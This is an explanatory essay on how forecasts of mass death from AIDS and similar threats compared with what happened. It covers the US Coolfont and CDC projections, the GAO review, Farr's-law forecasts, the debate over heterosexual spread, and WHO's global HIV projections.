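# Predictions of mass death from AIDS, Ebola and other threats, and what happened

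## What did the warnings say, and how can they be checked?

Since the 1960s, scientists, officials and journalists have warned that particular epidemics, famines or disasters would kill millions of people, and a few have warned of worse. The best-known warnings concern AIDS, Ebola, influenza, SARS (a coronavirus pneumonia that spread from China in 2003), mad cow disease, COVID-19, famine, and nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from a nuclear war might cause. Critics have used the failed warnings as an argument. The British science writer Matt Ridley, for example, has published a list of predicted disasters that never happened. Whether such a list proves anything depends on what the forecasters actually said.

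Predictions of deaths from AIDS varied so widely that anyone checking whether they came true has to specify which one. The Public Health Service's *Coolfont Report* (1986) projected that about 179,000 people in the United States would have died of the disease by the end of 1991, with a range of 141,000 to 201,000. A year later, the talk-show host Oprah Winfrey told her viewers that, according to research studies, a fifth of all heterosexuals "could be dead from AIDS" within three years. Gray (2004), in *What Ever Happened to AIDS and Straight Men?*, converts that to nearly 44 million people, which must include children because the whole country had only about 242 million inhabitants. That is about 245 times the official projection, and for a date one year earlier.

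### Four kinds of statement

A forecast states what its author expects to happen. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, call it an unconditional prediction. The forecaster has to allow for everything that might matter, including how people will behave when frightened and what governments will do, and the best forecasts express the remaining doubt as probabilities. A forecast misses when the outcome falls outside its stated range. If the author gave no range, one can only report how far the number was from the outcome.

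A scenario projection is a calculation of what would happen if stated assumptions held, so it is wrong only if they held and the outcome still differed. Jonathan Mann, who led the World Health Organization's work on AIDS, made an early projection of this kind in an interview with The Epidemiology Monitor. He estimated that five to ten million people worldwide carried the virus, but qualified that number with the words "If that is true--and that is an if." He also estimated that 10 to 30 per cent of carriers would develop AIDS within five years. Multiplying the low figures together and the high figures together gives a range of 500,000 to three million new cases.

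A worst case is the most severe outcome that a forecaster treats as possible. British advisers on COVID-19 planned around a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the pessimistic end of the serious possibilities. *Science and policy in extremis* (Birch 2021) describes the planning assumptions as intentionally pessimistic. Only a more severe outcome refutes a worst case. But if a forecaster issues twenty worst cases, each supposed to have a one-in-twenty chance, and no outcome comes close to any of them, the forecaster was too pessimistic.

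The remaining warnings are rhetoric, meaning language intended to alarm or rouse, with no calculation behind it that anyone can inspect. The evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* in April 1987 that AIDS might eventually claim "a full quarter or more of us", as quoted in *Normalcy as Terror*, a hostile commentary in Crisis Magazine. This is worded as a worst case, and it can't be proved wrong because it gives no date. Winfrey's prediction can be, because it gave both a share of the population and a deadline. But she was repeating research secondhand, so an error in her prediction would count against the broadcast rather than epidemiology.

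The modeller Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London complained, in the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, that projections, scenarios and reasonable worst cases often get "lumped together" as forecasts. This usually happens when a modeller calculates what would happen if nobody did anything, a headline writer leaves out that condition, and the public remembers the result as a forecast.

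### When the condition never came true

It sounds like an excuse to say that a projection wasn't wrong because its assumptions weren't met. There is a precise version of the point, however, and it cuts both ways. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, split the gap between a projection and the outcome into two parts:

projected − observed = (projected − what the assumed conditions would have produced) + (what the assumed conditions would have produced − observed)

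The first bracket is the model's own error. The second is the effect of conditions differing from those the model assumed. Suppose modellers project 1,000 deaths in a city if nobody is vaccinated, but half the city is vaccinated and 300 people die. The gap is 700. If 800 people would have died without vaccination, 200 of that gap is the model's error and 500 is the effect of vaccination. A much worse model that projected only 300 deaths without vaccination would have looked perfect, because its underestimate of 500 would have exactly offset the 500 deaths that vaccination prevented.

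Nobody observes the 800, so Howerton and Lessler propose three ways around the problem. The first is to score only the scenarios that turned out close to reality. The second is to rerun the model with the conditions that did occur and study its errors across many places. The third is to use differences between places, such as states with high and low vaccination, to estimate what the assumed conditions would have produced. Each method needs its own assumptions, and Howerton and Lessler trust the first least.

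The first is nevertheless the one that has been tried in practice on a large scale. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) examined 14 published rounds of projections, in which several teams had estimated cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead under differing assumptions. It excluded every week after an unforeseen variant had become dominant, then kept the scenarios closest to what had happened with vaccination and the virus. This left 31 per cent of the material. New variants had overturned the assumptions in half the rounds, after 22 weeks on average. Even in the remaining weeks, the teams' combined 95 per cent range for deaths contained the true figure only 78 per cent of the time, and the typical single model's range did so 42 per cent of the time. Unmet conditions therefore explained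 much of the error, but the projections were also overconfident.

An unmet condition also excuses a wrong projection only if the author offered the condition as a supposition. Mann said "if", but his figure for how many people carried the virus was his best estimate. If that figure had been far too high, he would have been wrong about the epidemic even though his multiplication was correct.

### The basic quantities

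Most epidemic forecasts use a few basic measures, which an invented outbreak can illustrate. A virus arrives in a town with ten cases. Each case infects two other people on average, and ten days pass between one case and the cases it causes. The average number of people each case infects, here two, is the reproduction number. Epidemiologists write it as R0 at the start of an outbreak, and as Re for its value under current conditions, after immunity or precautions have changed how the virus spreads. The outbreak grows if this number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. In this town, the doubling time, which is how long new cases take to double, is ten days.

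After day 50 the townspeople begin to keep the sick apart. Re falls to 1 and then to 0.5.

| Day | New cases if nothing changes | New cases if spread slows after day 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 160 | 160 |
| 50 | 320 | 320 |
| 60 | 640 | 320 |
| 70 | 1,280 | 160 |
| 80 | 2,560 | 80 |
| 90 | 5,120 | 40 |
| 100 | 10,240 | 20 |
| Total | 20,470 | 1,250 |

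The two columns are identical up to day 50. A forecaster who measured the doubling time that day and assumed it would stay constant would have predicted a number sixteen times too high, even with perfect data. The same calculation would have been fine as a scenario projection of what would happen if nothing changed.

The death rate also depends on which cases are counted. If laboratories confirm 500 of the town's 1,250 cases and 200 of those 500 patients die, the case fatality ratio, the share of counted cases that end in death, is 40 per cent. If another 50 people died without being tested, the virus killed 250 of all 1,250 people infected, or 20 per cent. The factor that turns confirmed cases into estimated ones, here 2.5, is called an under-reporting correction. In a real outbreak nobody knows it exactly, and a small change in it changes every figure calculated from it.

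Smil (2020), in *A Complete History of Pandemics*, counts 201 deaths among 329 laboratory-confirmed human cases of H5N1 bird flu between December 2003 and October 2007, or 61 per cent (the published text has "6 percent", evidently a slip). But people with mild infections seldom get a laboratory test, so the share of all infected people who died may well have been lower. Calculating such a percentage while an outbreak is still growing biases it downward, because some of the patients counted will die later.

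Counting excess deaths doesn't require a diagnosis. If the town normally buries 1,000 people in a hundred days and this time buries 1,300, the excess is 300. That includes the 250 people the virus killed and perhaps 50 who died of something else because the hospital was full. The method includes deaths that nobody tested for, but it depends on a good estimate of how many people would have died in a normal year.

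### How bad is bad?

The Black Death is one of two historical epidemics against which the warnings can be measured. It killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people in about four years, according to a Science Musings column (1987) that compared it with AIDS. Europe then had very roughly 80 million people and the world about 400 million, so the European deaths alone were 5 to 10 per cent of humanity. Estimates of the additional deaths in Asia and North Africa vary wildly.

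Smil gives 20 to 40 million deaths as the commonly cited range for the influenza of 1918–19, and 50 million as the best updated figure. He also puts the world population of the early 2000s at 3.4 times that of 1918, which implies about 1.85 billion people in 1918. The influenza therefore killed between 1 and 3 per cent of the world's population. His figures for the two later influenza pandemics are excess deaths.

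| Event | Estimated deaths | Share of world population | Same share of today's 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, Europe only, 1347–51 | 20–40 million | 5–10% | 415–830 million |
| Influenza, 1918–19 | 20–50 million | 1–3% | 90–225 million |
| Influenza, 1957–58 | over 2 million | about 0.07% | about 6 million |
| Influenza, 1968–69 | about 1 million | about 0.03% | about 2 million |

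Civilisation outlasted all of these. Around Messina in Sicily, where the plague came ashore in 1347, half the population had fled or died within six months, and it must have looked like the end. But across Europe at least as many people lived as died, and they still had the fields, tools, buildings and written records. An epidemic also runs short of people to infect, which pushes Re below 1 sooner or later. About 97 in every 100 people survived the 1918 flu, though by Smil's account its 675,000 American dead outnumbered the country's military deaths in all its twentieth-century wars. The same reasoning does not apply to every danger, because a disaster that ruined harvests as well as killing people would leave survivors much less to work with.

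Experts on disease have rarely predicted the end of civilisation. The officials who produced the Coolfont figures were drawing up a plan to prevent and control the disease. Gould's "full quarter" would have been a larger share of humanity than the European plague deaths in the table, yet Gould wrote that AIDS "should galvanize us and give us hope". Apocalyptic warnings tend not to be attributed to a named forecaster. In *The Pandemic Century*, a history of epidemic scares, Honigsbaum (2019) complains that "we're repeatedly told" the Apocalypse is a matter of when, not if, but does not identify who has said so.

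### The scoring rule

Every forecast, from AIDS to nuclear winter, should be compared with the outcome for the same place and date, using the same measure. The forecaster's own range should appear beside the headline number.

The Coolfont death figure covers the United States, up to the end of 1991, and only patients who met the government's 1985 definition of AIDS, so it can't be tested against world deaths or the number of Americans who carried the virus. The officials warned that their method might understate serious illness and death from AIDS by at least 20 per cent, because doctors missed or failed to report some cases. An outcome of 150,000 deaths would have been 16 per cent below the headline figure but still within the Public Health Service's range, so it would be unfair to call that a failure. But a forecaster can make a range so wide that nothing falls outside it. Mann's upper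 figure was six times his lower one. Modern scoring methods, including the one that Howerton, Contamin and colleagues used, therefore penalise a wide range as well as an outcome that falls outside it.

The rule has to apply to reassurances too, because a list of only failed alarms would leave out reassurances that proved wrong. Honigsbaum writes that in the summer of 2014, most infectious disease experts could not imagine that Ebola might cause an epidemic in a major city of Sierra Leone or Liberia, which it then did.

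## How accurate were AIDS forecasts for the United States?

In June 1986 the Public Health Service brought 85 doctors, epidemiologists, laboratory scientists and policy makers to the Coolfont conference centre in West Virginia to revise its plan against AIDS. Doctors had reported 21,517 American cases by then. To plan for future patients, officials projected 270,000 cumulative cases (with a range of 201,000 to 311,000) and 179,000 deaths by the end of 1991. The Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, repeated both estimates to the public without the ranges.

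The forecasts were close. Doctors eventually reported about 261,000 cases and 159,000 deaths up to that date. Some of the agreement was luck, though, because the government twice widened its definition of AIDS after the officials made their projection.

### How the officials extended the curve

The forecasts came from the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that collects case reports. Morgan and Curran explain the method in *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome*. They fitted a curve to the number of cases diagnosed each month and extended it to 1991, assuming that existing trends would continue, without trying to model who infected whom. Because reports arrived late, they first had to correct the counts for recent months. CDC had received 20,076 reports by the end of April 1986, but they estimated that doctors had already diagnosed 25,000 patients. For deaths, they assumed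 that half of all patients would die within a year of diagnosis and that only 12 per cent would live more than three years.

The forecast depended heavily on the shape of the curve. The case total had most recently doubled in 11 months, and at that pace 20,000 cases in April 1986 would have become nearly 1.5 million by the end of 1991. But Morgan and Curran noticed that the doubling time had lengthened from about six months early in the epidemic, so they chose a quadratic curve, which allowed it to keep lengthening.

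CDC used the same method for a second projection in 1988. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, printed the formula in its review of AIDS forecasts, GAO (1989):

(Y^0.29 − 1) / 0.29 = 29.58 + 1.289t − 0.0145t²

Y is the number of cases diagnosed in a quarter, and t is the number of quarters since the second quarter of 1985. The left-hand side compresses large numbers so that, as the epidemic grows, the random scatter around the curve stays about the same size. The formula gives about 2,400 cases at t = 0 and about 17,500 at t = 30, the last quarter of 1992. The last term is negative, so growth slows a little more each quarter. The curve would have peaked in 1996 if extended that far.

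Five years is a long time for an epidemic forecast, but AIDS develops slowly enough to make one feasible. Adults carried the virus, now called HIV, for an average of four years or more before they developed AIDS. Most people who would fall ill by 1991 had therefore caught it before the Coolfont meeting, and Morgan and Curran expected even effective prevention to have little effect on the number of cases before 1990.

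The Public Health Service also made a rough check of its forecast. It estimated that 1 to 1.5 million Americans carried the virus and that 20 to 30 per cent of them would develop AIDS by the end of 1991. This gives 200,000 to 450,000 cases, a range so wide that its agreement with the 270,000 proved little. The estimate of carriers was also too high. After a workshop in 1989, Karon, Dondero and colleagues estimated in *HIV Prevalence Estimates and AIDS Case Projections for the United States* that there were about 750,000 carriers at the start of 1986. This mistake did not affect the 270,000, because the curve didn't use the number of carriers.

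A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, reviewed the projections in 1986. In *The Future Course of the Epidemic and Available National Resources*, the committee called them reasonable for planning. It expected them to be highly accurate in the short term but had little faith in them beyond five years. It also distrusted the confidence bounds, because there was little basis for estimating how the errors would be distributed.

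### What the doctors reported

*AIDS cases and deaths, by year and age group, through December 1999* is a copy of CDC's yearly figures. Its total of 733,374 cases matches the total in CDC's *HIV/AIDS Surveillance Report* for 1999. The table below compares Morgan and Curran's yearly figures and the Coolfont totals with the eventual count.

| Year | Projected cases (range) | Cases counted | Projected deaths (range) | Deaths counted |
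|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 15,800 (14,800–16,400) | 19,400 | 9,000 (8,700–9,200) | 12,200 |
| 1987 | 23,000 (21,000–25,000) | 29,100 | 14,000 (13,000–15,000) | 16,500 |
| 1988 | 33,000 (27,000–36,000) | 36,100 | 21,000 (18,000–23,000) | 21,200 |
| 1989 | 45,000 (33,000–51,000) | 43,400 | 30,000 (24,000–33,000) | 27,800 |
| 1990 | 58,000 (40,000–69,000) | 49,400 | 41,000 (31,000–47,000) | 31,700 |
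| 1991 | 74,000 (46,000–92,000) | 60,500 | 54,000 (37,000–64,000) | 37,000 |
| All years to end of 1991 | 270,000 (201,000–311,000) | 261,000 | 179,000 (141,000–201,000) | 159,000 |

Total cases were 3 per cent below the projection and total deaths 11 per cent below, both well inside the ranges. The projections were less accurate for individual years, but the errors partly cancelled in the totals. They were too low for 1986 and 1987, when cases and deaths both exceeded the upper bounds, and too high for 1990 and 1991. For 1991 alone, the officials projected 17,000 more deaths than occurred.

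How accurate the forecasts appear also depends on when the cases were counted. In 1988 officials compared the projection for its first two years with the cases reported so far, 15,900 for 1986 and 20,600 for 1987. They found that the total was 94 per cent of the projection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AIDS in U.S.* Later that year officials adjusted for late reports in the *Report of the Workgroup on Epidemiology and Surveillance* (1988), raising the counts to 17,100 and 25,200, slightly above the projection. By 1999 the count for those two years was a quarter above the projection.

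Changes in the definition of AIDS matter more than late reports. In September 1987 CDC added HIV-related dementia and wasting, and began to accept some diagnoses that a doctor had made without laboratory confirmation of the particular illness. In 1993 it added people whose blood tests showed severe immune damage, even if they had none of the listed illnesses, as well as HIV carriers with lung tuberculosis, recurrent pneumonia or invasive cervical cancer. Doctors could apply the 1993 rules retrospectively, so a patient reported in 1993 might enter the count for 1991. The *HIV/AIDS Surveillance Report* for December 1993 has separate counts for each definition:

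| Definition the patients met | Diagnosed by end of 1991 | Diagnosed by end of 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition in use before September 1987 | 175,385 | 205,102 |
| Only the 1987 definition | 59,931 | 78,112 |
| Only the 1993 definition | 12,621 | 32,285 |
| All | 247,937 | 315,499 |

The Coolfont projection used the oldest definition. Under that definition there were 175,000 cases, 35 per cent below the projection and outside its range. This comparison is too harsh, because many patients whom doctors reported under the 1987 rules would have met the older ones after another test or a few more months of illness. A fair count lies between 175,000 and 235,000. It would reach 201,000, the bottom of the officials' range, if about 43 per cent of the patients in the second row would have qualified under the old rules. That seems plausible, but nobody knows the true share. A narrow miss would also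 be only weak evidence against the method, because Morgan and Curran's ranges were 68 per cent bounds, and the outcome would fall outside them about one time in three even if the model were perfect.

The most likely reason for an overestimate is a change in trend that the curve could not capture. In mid-1987, growth in new cases slowed among gay and bisexual men who did not inject drugs, most clearly in New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Karon and colleagues considered three explanations. New infections among gay men had fallen in the early 1980s, but because of the long incubation period, the drop may not have shown up in case counts until 1987. Doctors had also begun to prescribe zidovudine (AZT), the first drug against the virus. In one model, treating 5,000 to 7,000 men with severe immune damage but not yet AIDS could account for the whole slowdown, and about 4,000 such men received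 the drug between March and September. Finally, doctors might have been reporting fewer of their cases, but a preliminary look at death records gave no sign of that.

Patients also lived longer than Morgan and Curran had assumed. Under their assumption, 88 per cent would die within three years. Of the adults diagnosed in the second half of 1990, 69 per cent had died by the end of 1993, at least three years later. Treatment probably accounts for some of the difference, but the wider definitions also included patients at an earlier stage of the disease, and some deaths went unreported.

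### The second official projection

In 1988 the Public Health Service projected 365,000 cases and 263,000 deaths by the end of 1992. This time the ranges were much wider, at 205,000 to 440,000 cases and 180,000 to 300,000 deaths, because the new definition of AIDS had disrupted the trend. The eventual count for that date was about 340,000 cases and 200,000 deaths. Both were within the ranges, but deaths were 24 per cent below the projected 263,000.

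The raw comparison is misleading here too, because the 340,000 includes people who met only the 1993 definition, which did not exist when the officials made the projection. Without them, the count at the end of 1993 was 283,000. CDC had also raised its projection by 19 per cent to allow for cases that doctors diagnosed but never reported. If that allowance applies to the whole total, the officials were projecting about 307,000 reported cases, 8 per cent more than 283,000. The same correction lowers the projected deaths to about 221,000, compared with 200,000 counted. That is a good result for a forecast more than four years ahead, although the projected ranges were so wide that the outcome was likely to fall within them.

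### Thirteen forecasts and an auditor's correction

GAO reviewed 13 national forecasts, made between 1986 and 1988, of the number of AIDS cases by the end of 1991, and sorted them by method. The forecasts' best estimates ranged from about 120,000 to 400,000.

| Method | How it worked | Best estimates for the end of 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Extended the trend in reported cases | 200,000–325,000 |
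| Back-calculation | Estimated past infections from cases, then projected the illnesses still to come | 120,000–295,000 |
| Large-scale simulation | Assumed a path for infections across society | 160,000–400,000 |
| Individual-level simulation | Modelled risky behaviour and transmission between people | about 250,000 |

GAO illustrated back-calculation with an invented example. Suppose doctors diagnose 100 cases in the first year of an epidemic, and 5 per cent of infected people fall ill within a year. Then about 2,000 people were infected. If 35 per cent fall ill within six years, there will be another 600 cases over the next five years, or 700 in all. The result depends heavily on the assumed incubation period. In 1986 the statisticians Ron Brookmeyer and Mitchell Gail calculated a total of 121,000 cases by assuming a median incubation of 4.3 years and no infections after 1985. They called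 this the minimum size of the epidemic. With better data on incubation, Brookmeyer and a colleague later forecast well over 200,000.

The highest number in the review was 750,000 AIDS cases by the end of 1991. An analyst at the Rand Corporation, a research institute, had taken the top Coolfont estimate of 1.5 million carriers and assumed that half would develop AIDS by then. Rand told GAO that this was a step in a calculation of hospital costs and not a plausible forecast of cases.

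Most of the best estimates were near 250,000, close to the eventual official count. GAO thought they were too low. It estimated that the case reports behind the forecasts included only about two-thirds of all AIDS and other fatal HIV-related illness. It rejected forecasts that assumed no new infections or no further spread among heterosexuals, multiplied many of the rest by up to 1.5, and got a "more realistic" range of 300,000 to 480,000.

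That range was too high as a forecast of reported cases, but GAO was trying to estimate a larger total that included illness doctors never diagnosed as AIDS or never reported. Karon and colleagues estimated that 85 per cent of diagnosed cases were reported to CDC. Dividing the 261,000 by 0.85 gives 307,000, just inside the range. The upper end is much harder to defend, since 480,000 would mean that the surveillance system had missed nearly half the total. The forecasts GAO started from also relied mainly on patients diagnosed before July 1987, so they largely missed the slowdown, and GAO's multiplication made that error larger.

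### The forecast that the epidemic was nearly over

*Farr's Law Applied to AIDS Projections* (1990), published a year after the GAO review, is the clearest American example of a falsely reassuring forecast. In it, Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir used a rule proposed by the Victorian statistician William Farr. Farr thought that an epidemic's growth slows in a regular way, so its peak and end can be predicted from early figures. Suppose yearly cases are 100, 400 and 800, so they multiply by four and then by two. If the multiplier keeps halving, the next three years will bring 800, 400 and 100 cases, a fall that mirrors the rise.

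Bregman and Langmuir fitted a bell-shaped curve to the cases diagnosed from 1982 to 1987. They concluded that AIDS had peaked in late 1988 and would cause about 200,000 cases in all. The count passed that number before the end of 1991 and reached 733,374 by the end of 1999. The forecast was too low even under the narrower pre-1987 definition of AIDS, which gave 205,000 cases by the end of 1992, nearly 30,000 of them diagnosed that year.

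They were partly right, in that growth was ending. Under the old definition, yearly cases were almost flat at around 30,000 from 1990 to 1992, whereas CDC's original curve was still climbing steeply. But a bell curve also falls as quickly as it rises, and cases could not fall that quickly while people kept catching the virus. Karon and colleagues estimated that at least 40,000 adults and adolescents were still becoming infected each year.

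### The epidemic among heterosexuals

Oprah Winfrey's prediction to her viewers was far higher than any in the GAO review. About 122,000 Americans with AIDS had died by the end of 1990, the deadline in her broadcast. By Gray's conversion, her prediction implied about 360 times as many deaths. Stephen Jay Gould's warning about a quarter of the population had no deadline, but the deaths reported by the end of 1999 amounted to less than 0.2 per cent of the American population.

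Both warnings depended on the virus spreading widely among people who were neither gay men nor drug users. In 1986 this was an open scientific question. Curran, one of the two people behind CDC's sober projection, told reporters at an international conference that the world had "denied the heterosexual connection", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Expert Predicts 300,000 New Cases Worldwide in 1991*. Some of the experts who advised the Institute of Medicine expected HIV to be a minor problem among heterosexuals, while others thought that perhaps millions of people who had many partners or paid for sex would eventually be affected. The institute's committee expected substantially more infections, mostly among people already at risk of other sexually transmitted diseases and in places where AIDS or drug injection was already common.

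The officials at Coolfont said they knew too little to predict future infections among heterosexuals. They did project AIDS cases in this group, because most of the future patients would already be carrying the virus. They expected yearly cases to rise from 1,100 in 1986 to nearly 7,000 in 1991, or a little over 9 per cent of the total. The heterosexual category included many patients whose source of infection was unknown.

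By the end of 1993, according to the *HIV/AIDS Surveillance Report*, doctors had reported 23,166 cases that they attributed to heterosexual contact, about 6 per cent of all cases. Two-thirds of these patients were women, and more than half had caught the virus from a partner who injected drugs. The true number was probably higher, because the CDC did not know how another 19,000 patients had been infected. Still, this was much closer to what the committee had expected than to an epidemic among heterosexuals in general.

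Thousands of people could catch HIV from partners who injected drugs without starting a general epidemic, provided the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects) was below one among heterosexuals with no connection to drug injection. Suppose, for illustration, that it was one-half. If 100 people caught the virus from partners who injected drugs, they would infect 50 others, who would infect 25, and so on. The chain would add only about 100 infections before it died out.

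Karon and colleagues had data showing that the virus was spreading unevenly in the late 1980s. Each year, 3 to 9 per cent of injecting drug users in New York City became infected, compared with 1 to 3 per cent of gay men in research studies and about one in 30,000 repeat blood donors to the Red Cross. Blood banks asked people at high risk not to donate, so the rate among donors understates the risk to everyone else, but the gap is far too large to be explained by this.

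One reason was that vaginal intercourse transmitted the virus less easily than many had feared. *Misleading Impression* (Bennett and Sharpe, 1996), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, cites a study that put the risk from one heterosexual encounter without a condom at one in five million if the partner was outside the high-risk groups. The risk was as high as one in 50 for one act of anal sex with an infected partner or one injection with a contaminated needle. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the second assumes exposure to the virus, while the first is low partly because few partners outside the high-risk groups were infected.

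Scientists already believed that HIV spread mainly between men and women in central Africa, so biology can't be the whole explanation. The Institute of Medicine's committee pointed to conditions in the region that were much less common in the United States, including unscreened blood transfusions and the reuse of unsterile needles in clinics.

### Did the government exaggerate?

The journalist Michael Fumento made the best-known case against the warnings in *The Myth of Heterosexual AIDS* (1990). He argued that there would be no self-sustaining epidemic among heterosexuals outside the groups already affected, and that officials and the press had led the public to expect one. The case reports support his first claim.

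Bennett and Sharpe supplied much of the evidence on what officials knew. By 1987 CDC understood fairly well who was catching the virus, yet its national campaign, which began that October, presented AIDS as a danger to everyone. In one television advertisement a Baptist minister's son said, "If I can get AIDS, anyone can," but viewers didn't learn that he was gay. The government then sent 117 million households a brochure that prominently pictured a woman who had AIDS but did not mention that she had shared needles. The brochure did explain the risks of anal sex and drug injection, and it was literally true that anyone could catch the virus. But the campaign was deceptive because it featured people whose risks were unusual and left those risks out.

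The officials defended themselves largely on political grounds. Walter Dowdle, who helped to create CDC's AIDS office, had already tried to publish a brochure that mentioned condoms, but it went to the Reagan White House for review and never came out. Television networks refused to run advertisements promoting condoms, and Senator Jesse Helms and other politicians were blocking campaigns aimed at gay men. In a 1987 Gallup poll, 43 per cent of Americans regarded AIDS as a punishment for moral decline. Dowdle thought the public would give AIDS a low priority as long as they saw it as a disease of gay men and drug users. Helene Gayle, who ran CDC's AIDS prevention work in 1996, said the agency had needed "to build a base of understanding" first. Some CDC scientists also worried that HIV might still spread among American heterosexuals as it had in Africa.

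A general warning might have been useful, but it still left an inaccurate impression. John Ward, who headed the CDC branch that counted AIDS cases, told Bennett and Sharpe that he saw little downside "in slightly exaggerating" the risk, since people might use condoms or avoid sex with strangers. Harold Jaffe, then the agency's head of epidemiology, disagreed publicly and wanted the help to go to those who most needed it. The campaign can't have started the alarm, because Gould's essay appeared six months before the first advertisement. But it probably added to the alarm. The share of Americans who thought AIDS was likely to become an epidemic rose from 51 per cent in 1987 to 69 per cent in 1988.

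Federal spending on AIDS prevention more than doubled in the year after the campaign began, from $136 million to $304 million, as the campaign's designers had hoped. Much of the money went to people at little risk. Government-funded sites carried out 2.4 million HIV tests in 1994, and only 13 per cent were for gay or bisexual men or people who injected drugs. In California, where men who had sex with men made up 85 per cent of AIDS cases, a study found that programmes for them received 9 per cent of the state's prevention money between 1989 and 1992.

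## How accurate were AIDS forecasts for Africa, Asia and the world?

Surgeon General Koop's forecast for the whole world was much less accurate than his American one. In Dubrow's *Surgeon General C. Everett Koop Forecasts the Death Toll from AIDS* (1987), an interview for People Weekly, Koop predicted that AIDS would kill between 50 and 100 million people by the early years of the twenty-first century. UNAIDS/WHO (2005) estimated that it had killed a little over 25 million since 1981, about half of Koop's lower figure. Koop also saw no prospect of a cure or vaccine, and was right about that.

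UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on AIDS, estimates in *Global HIV statistics* (2026) that 44.2 million people had died of AIDS by the end of 2025, with a range of 33.8 to 61.1 million. The best estimate is below Koop's minimum, which the total would reach in about 2036 at the 2025 rate of 570,000 deaths a year. The toll is still close to that of the influenza of 1918–19, for which Smil gives 50 million as the best updated figure, but the AIDS deaths occurred over more than forty years.

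Koop's range of 50 to 100 million deaths matches the range of infections in a projection that the World Health Organization (WHO) published that spring. According to the Los Angeles Times' *50-100 Million May Have AIDS Virus by 1991*, WHO thought that 5 to 10 million people carried the virus and that 50 to 100 million might do so by 1991. The number infected would have had to double about every 15 months. In February 1991 WHO's estimate was only 8 to 10 million, as Blaxter (1991) noted in *AIDS Worldwide*, so the projection had been at least five times too high. Koop may not have had the projection in mind, but untreated HIV kills nearly everyone who carries it, usually after about ten years, so 50 to 100 million infections would have led to roughly his death toll.

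Treatment can't explain why deaths fell short of Koop's forecast. Linear interpolation between UNAIDS's current estimates for selected years suggests that about 56 million people had been infected by the end of 2005, of whom about 24 million had died. To reach Koop's minimum by then, nine in ten of those infected would have had to die, many of them within a few years of catching the virus.

### What a panel of experts expected

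By 1990 WHO was publishing much lower numbers. James Chin, who ran its AIDS surveillance, had worked with P. A. Sato and Jonathan Mann on a projection to 2000, which Khodakevich's *Global AIDS Situation and Projections to the Year 2000* reproduces. They could not extend a curve of reported cases, as American officials had done, because most poor countries had begun reporting cases only in 1986 or 1987 and missed many of them. So they used the Delphi method, in which organisers send experts a questionnaire, show them everyone's answers and ask them to answer again.

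Chin and his colleagues told the experts to assume that 5.1 million people carried HIV in mid-1988 and that no vaccine or curative drug would appear before 2000. On average, the experts expected 18.3 million infections by mid-2000 if countries did not coordinate their prevention work, and 12.2 million if they did. Their estimates varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 7.4 million for the higher projection.

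To estimate AIDS cases, Chin's team spread about 12 million new adult infections evenly over the twelve years, then used data on how quickly infected people fell ill. They projected about 6 million adult cases by 2000 without coordinated prevention and 5 million with it. The difference was small because more than 3 million of those cases would be in people who already had the virus in 1988.

The table compares the experts' answers with the figures in the UN's *Global Spread Of HIV/AIDS Epidemic* (2000). All numbers are in millions.

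| Area | Assumed infected, 1988 | Projected for 2000, no coordination | Projected for 2000, with coordination | Living with HIV, UN estimate for 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa (projections include parts of the Caribbean) | 2.5 | 10.5 | 7.6 | 25.3 |
| Rest of the world | 2.6 | 7.8 | 4.6 | 10.8 |
| World | 5.1 | 18.3 | 12.2 | 36.1 |

The UN's total was twice the experts' higher projection, and Africa accounted for more than four-fifths of the difference. However, the UN's figures were themselves too high. Officials believed at the time that 58 million people had been infected since the epidemic began (*AIDS Alert International*) and that 21.8 million had died (California Healthline, *UNAIDS/WHO Releases World AIDS Epidemic Update*). Current UNAIDS estimates imply about 43 million infections by the end of 2000. They also imply at least 13 million deaths by then, because about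 24 million people had died by the end of 2005 and no year's toll exceeded 2.1 million. That leaves about 30 million people alive with the virus at the end of 2000.

Even by these lower numbers, the panel was far too optimistic. It expected about a million new infections a year, but UNAIDS now estimates that annual infections peaked at 3.5 million in 1994. Part of the error came from the starting figure. WHO believed that 5 to 10 million people were infected in 1988 but always used the lower number for projections, and Chin's team warned that this might make the results conservative.

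Peter Piot, who then led UNAIDS, gave another explanation in Health24's *Researchers stunned by rapid HIV spread*. Piot thought one mistake was "the expectation that this would peak several years ago." By today's estimates, new infections had peaked six years before he spoke. But the forecasters had badly underestimated how high the peak would be.

NIAID (1995), a summary by the American government's institute for infectious diseases, quotes a WHO projection that 30 to 40 million people would have caught HIV by 2000. That was only slightly too low if the true number was 43 million. Also in the 1990s, the Global AIDS Policy Coalition, which Mann helped to lead after leaving WHO, estimated that there could be up to 110 million infections, about two and a half times too many. Mann therefore endorsed one projection that was much too low and, within a few years, an upper estimate that was much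 too high.

### Would Africa's population shrink?

In 1988 the biologists Roy Anderson, Robert May and Angela McLean argued in *Nature* that AIDS could cause the populations of the worst-affected developing countries to start to shrink within a few decades. Their paper, *Possible demographic consequences of AIDS in developing countries*, used simple equations for births, deaths and the spread of the virus. The result depended on how much of the population eventually caught HIV, so the paper gave a scenario projection.

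Many African populations were growing by about 3 per cent a year, and about half of their people were adults. As a rough calculation, if a quarter of adults had the virus and lived with it for ten years, one adult in forty would die of AIDS each year. Those deaths would equal 1.25 per cent of the whole population and cut growth from 3 per cent to 1.75 per cent. For adult deaths alone to stop growth, about 60 per cent of adults would have to be infected. The real threshold is lower, because some babies catch the virus from their mothers and women who die young have fewer children, but it is still very high.

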